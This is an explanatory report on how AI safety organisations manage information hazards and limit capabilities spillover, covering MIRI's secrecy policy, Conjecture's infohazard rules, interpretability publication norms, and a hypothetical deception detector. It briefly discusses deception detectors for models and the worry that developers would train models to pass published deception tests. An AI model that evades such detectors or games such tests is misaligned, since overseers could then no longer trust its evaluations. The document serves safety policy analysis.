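Anthropic has almost certainly helped make AI more capable and more attractive to investors. It is uncertain whether AI would be less advanced without Anthropic, because its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and helped that company move faster. Anthropic's customers might also have had to rely on developers that did less safety research. Amodei's call would be much better evidence for the frontier argument if it led developers to agree on a slower pace, but they had not done so by November 2026.

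## How can an organisation limit its contribution to capabilities?

An organisation can limit what it publishes, what it sells and how much computing it uses, even though it cannot reliably predict which of its projects will speed up AI. In doing so it gives up outside criticism or income, and outsiders can check only some of these limits.

### MIRI's closed research

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it expected a specific safety benefit from releasing them. It worried that publishing alignment research could speed up AI, and *2018 Update* uses two examples from mathematics to explain why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, which shows how large a rounding error could be but makes no calculation faster. Publishing a discovery like that would not speed up AI. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph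 by itself, but it helped researchers invent the machine learning that can. MIRI thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and that it could take years to find out which.

MIRI also expected secrecy to help its researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could develop an idea before judging whether it was safe to release.

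MIRI expected that withholding research would make it harder to recruit researchers, get scientific feedback and persuade donors. Its donors mostly stayed, and MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports about $6.4 million of support that year, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million. But over two thirds of the support came from Open Philanthropy. A new group without such a loyal funder would struggle to raise money for research that donors cannot read.

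By then MIRI's main closed project had "largely failed", in Soares's words. The project had looked for an alternative to today's training methods that would produce AI people could align. Soares did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or the team had made mistakes. Open projects fail too, so the failure is weak evidence against secrecy. But because the work was secret, outsiders had little chance to find a flaw early, and anyone who tries something similar will find it hard to learn from the failure.

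In 2018 MIRI also said it was not trying to influence the wider field. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024) describes almost the opposite approach to communication, with MIRI sharing its view of the danger with a broad audience.

### Conjecture's rules on secrets

An information hazard is information that could do harm if it spread. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up AI capabilities, such as new code or theory that makes training faster. It does not cover facts that might embarrass the company. The policy also forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture is using, or even considering, a published technique for faster training, because this would draw attention to the technique.

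| Category | Who may know | How staff can release it more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project and the infohazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood Research | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Conjecture assumes that it cannot take the information back |

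Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, as posted on a forum, explains why even colleagues should not know everything. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is 21%. By the same calculation, the chance for five people is 77%.

Leahy, as coordinator, had access to every secret. Staff could ask him to make a new project secret, and he needed a good reason to refuse. He could also veto sharing a secret with another person. He judged whether a leak was deliberate, and a deliberate leak meant dismissal. If colleagues suspected Leahy himself of leaking, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would judge the case.

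This gave the chief executive a lot of power. If Conjecture had drifted towards capabilities research, Leahy might have been the only person who could see it, because employees who might have objected would have known only their own projects. The critics raised this problem in 2023 and thought Leahy could also overturn the policy. A company could reduce the danger by letting an independent director see every secret project. In the example of five people, adding the director lowers the chance of keeping a secret by only three percentage points, from 77% to 74%.

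Forum readers also raised practical problems. One warned Conjecture that a busy coordinator could delay projects by months. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because all of them must agree. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, five people will all agree 59% of the time, but 20 people will all agree only 12% of the time.

Conjecture published the rules partly so that others could hold it to them. But outsiders could not see whether staff followed the rules, and they could not properly assess cognitive emulation while Conjecture withheld the details.

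METR's agreement with Anthropic is better in this respect, because it lets METR say when material has been redacted and whether its conclusions depend on that material. An alignment organisation could ask an outside reviewer to make a similar statement about the information the organisation keeps secret.

### Publishing interpretability research

According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, concern about H3, a language model design that drew on interpretability research, helped prompt a broader discussion of publication in 2023. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Lawrence Chan argued in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* that no single rule fits all interpretability work. They thought basic insights into neural networks were riskier to publish than detection methods such as probes, and that further evidence for a known finding carried very little risk.

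One suggestion is to choose the audience to suit the risk. A team can send a risky result to a few trusted researchers and post a safer one on an alignment forum, where many readers care about safety. A conference paper reaches far more people who mainly want better models, but it also brings academic criticism and helps newcomers find jobs.

Hobbhahn and Chan also warned against relying on a good track record. A few discoveries probably cause most of the benefit and most of the harm, so five harmless publications do not show that a major one will be harmless.

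Researchers who were consulted disagreed about how much secrecy is worthwhile. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought choosing the right research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, since a project that is harmful to publish is usually not worth starting. Lucius thought that anyone who understood models well enough to align them would probably also know how to make them much more capable. If so, avoiding projects that would be harmful to publish could rule out the research most useful for alignment.

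Nate Soares preferred a large community that shares its research internally and promises not to use it for capabilities. Such a community would keep some outside review, but its members would need to trust one another, and newcomers would have trouble joining.

A reply to the post objected that software tools improve when thousands of people use and fix them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if every developer then had good tools for looking inside models. This is a strong argument for publishing tools, but a weaker one for publishing a theory that needs only a few expert readers.

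Some researchers want interpretability to improve models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements and calls for methods that lead clearly from analysing models to improving them. An alignment group therefore can't assume that other interpretability researchers share its caution about advancing capabilities.

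### Limits on products and customers

Keeping a method secret does little good if the organisation sells a product that has the same effect.

| Measure | Risk it reduces | Main cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to train frontier models | Rivals hurry because they see a new competitor | Less research on the newest kinds of model | Computing bills, if an auditor confirms them |
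| Outside review before release | A product reveals a useful technique or attracts investment in capabilities | Delay, and reviewers learn the company's plans | The advice, if reviewers may publish it |
| Refusal of some customers or uses | A developer uses a safety tool to build a stronger model | Lost sales | The customer list, but seldom how customers use the tool |
| Detection products only | The product directly makes models more capable | A smaller market | A model's scores with and without the product |

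At its launch, Conjecture said it did not intend to push the capabilities frontier and would ask many researchers about the risks of its products before releasing them. These statements left it a lot of freedom, because it still wanted models close to the best and did not say that the researchers could stop a release. A limit on the computing power used for any one training run would be easier to check, and reviewers would have more influence if the company had to publish its reasons for overruling them.

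An organisation with few customers loses a large share of its income when it refuses one. If the hypothetical 15-person organisation turned down one $900,000 evaluation, it would lose almost a quarter of its $4 million budget. It could instead refuse only certain kinds of work. For example, it could test a developer's models for deception but decline to build training environments.

A contract could also limit what the customer does with a tool. The terms that Apollo and Transluce described for their work at OpenAI in November 2026 concern access and publication. A seller of a deception detector could add a clause that allows a developer to monitor models with the detector but not to use it as a reward in training. To know whether the developer complied, the seller would need staff working at the developer or a right to inspect training records.

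Work on detection can also improve performance, as Goodfire's use of probes in training shows. Hobbhahn and Chan also feared that developers would train their models to pass published tests for deception. An organisation can guard against this by keeping some tests private, but outsiders then cannot check them.

### How to show that a company is not competing

In 2022 Conjecture could offer other developers only public statements and a promise to act consistently with them. Leahy said he would gladly bind himself irreversibly to humanity's interests if the public could verify it. But he knew of no mechanism for doing this and called most attempts "security theater".

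Conjecture's narrower problem, proving that it was not racing, is easier to solve in 2026 than in 2022 because leading models now cost far more to train. The hypothetical organisation spends at most $600,000 a year on computing. A $500 million training run would cost more than 800 times as much, so audited accounts could show that the organisation is not training a comparable model. The accounts would have to include donated computing and any runs by partners, since an organisation could otherwise train its model elsewhere.

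A company that expects to grow could put a limit on computing power in its charter and give an independent charity a veto over changes. The limit would also have to follow a published rule, such as staying at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run. Investors would probably pay less for shares in a company that could never compete at the frontier, and accepting that cost would help make the company's promise believable.

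This would only address the fear that the company is building a rival model. It would not show that the company's ideas are harmless, because a team with a small computing budget can still discover a technique that larger developers use.

### A discovery that helps both sides

Suppose five researchers at the 15-person organisation find a pattern in a model's activations that appears when the model is deceiving someone. The same pattern also shows which training examples the model learns nothing from. By skipping those examples, a developer could save $100 million on a $500 million training run.

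At first, the researchers should keep the whole discovery secret from everyone except the infohazard coordinator and an independent director. They should also check the terms of their grants, because a funder with an open-source rule like the Foresight Institute's might not let them keep the method secret.

The team then needs to know whether publishing the detector would reveal the saving. They could describe only the detector, in confidence, to three trusted outsiders and ask them to spend a week looking for ways to make training cheaper. If none finds the saving, the team might guess that a developer has a 30% chance of finding it after publication.

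The next table uses the earlier test, months saved on alignment minus months by which dangerous AI arrives sooner. All the inputs are guesses.

| Choice | Months saved on alignment | Chance that the saving spreads | Net gain if the saving speeds up AI by 1 month | Net gain if it speeds up AI by 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 2 | 100% | 1 | −1 |
| Publish only the detector | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
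| Share the detector with trusted groups | 0.5 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tell nobody else | 0 | 5% | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Publishing only the detector looks best under both assumptions. But if all three outsiders quickly found the saving, its chance of spreading might be 90%. Publishing the detector would then gain 0.6 months if the saving speeds up AI by one month, but lose 1.2 months if it speeds up AI by three. In that case, the team should start with the trusted groups and keep the option of publishing later, because it cannot withdraw a publication.

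If the outsiders don't find it, and the team publishes the detector but keeps some test cases private, the organisation can also sell tests of finished models, since the saving is useful only during training. It should keep control of the software and forbid customers from using the results in training. Customers who reject these terms can still use the published detector, so the terms protect only the unpublished parts.

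A developer might offer $20 million for the saving, enough to run the organisation for five years. Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought that people working on risky discoveries should have no stake in any profits. The independent director should therefore be able to veto the sale, and should hold no shares in the organisation or the developer.

Finally, the organisation has to be careful how it proves that it is not competing. If it published its computing bills beside detailed results for the models it trained, an expert might notice that it trains them unusually cheaply. Instead, an auditor could examine both in confidence and publish only whether the organisation stayed below its limit. The team should reconsider every six months whether to keep its cost-saving method secret, and release the rest of its evidence if somebody else publishes the method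 first.
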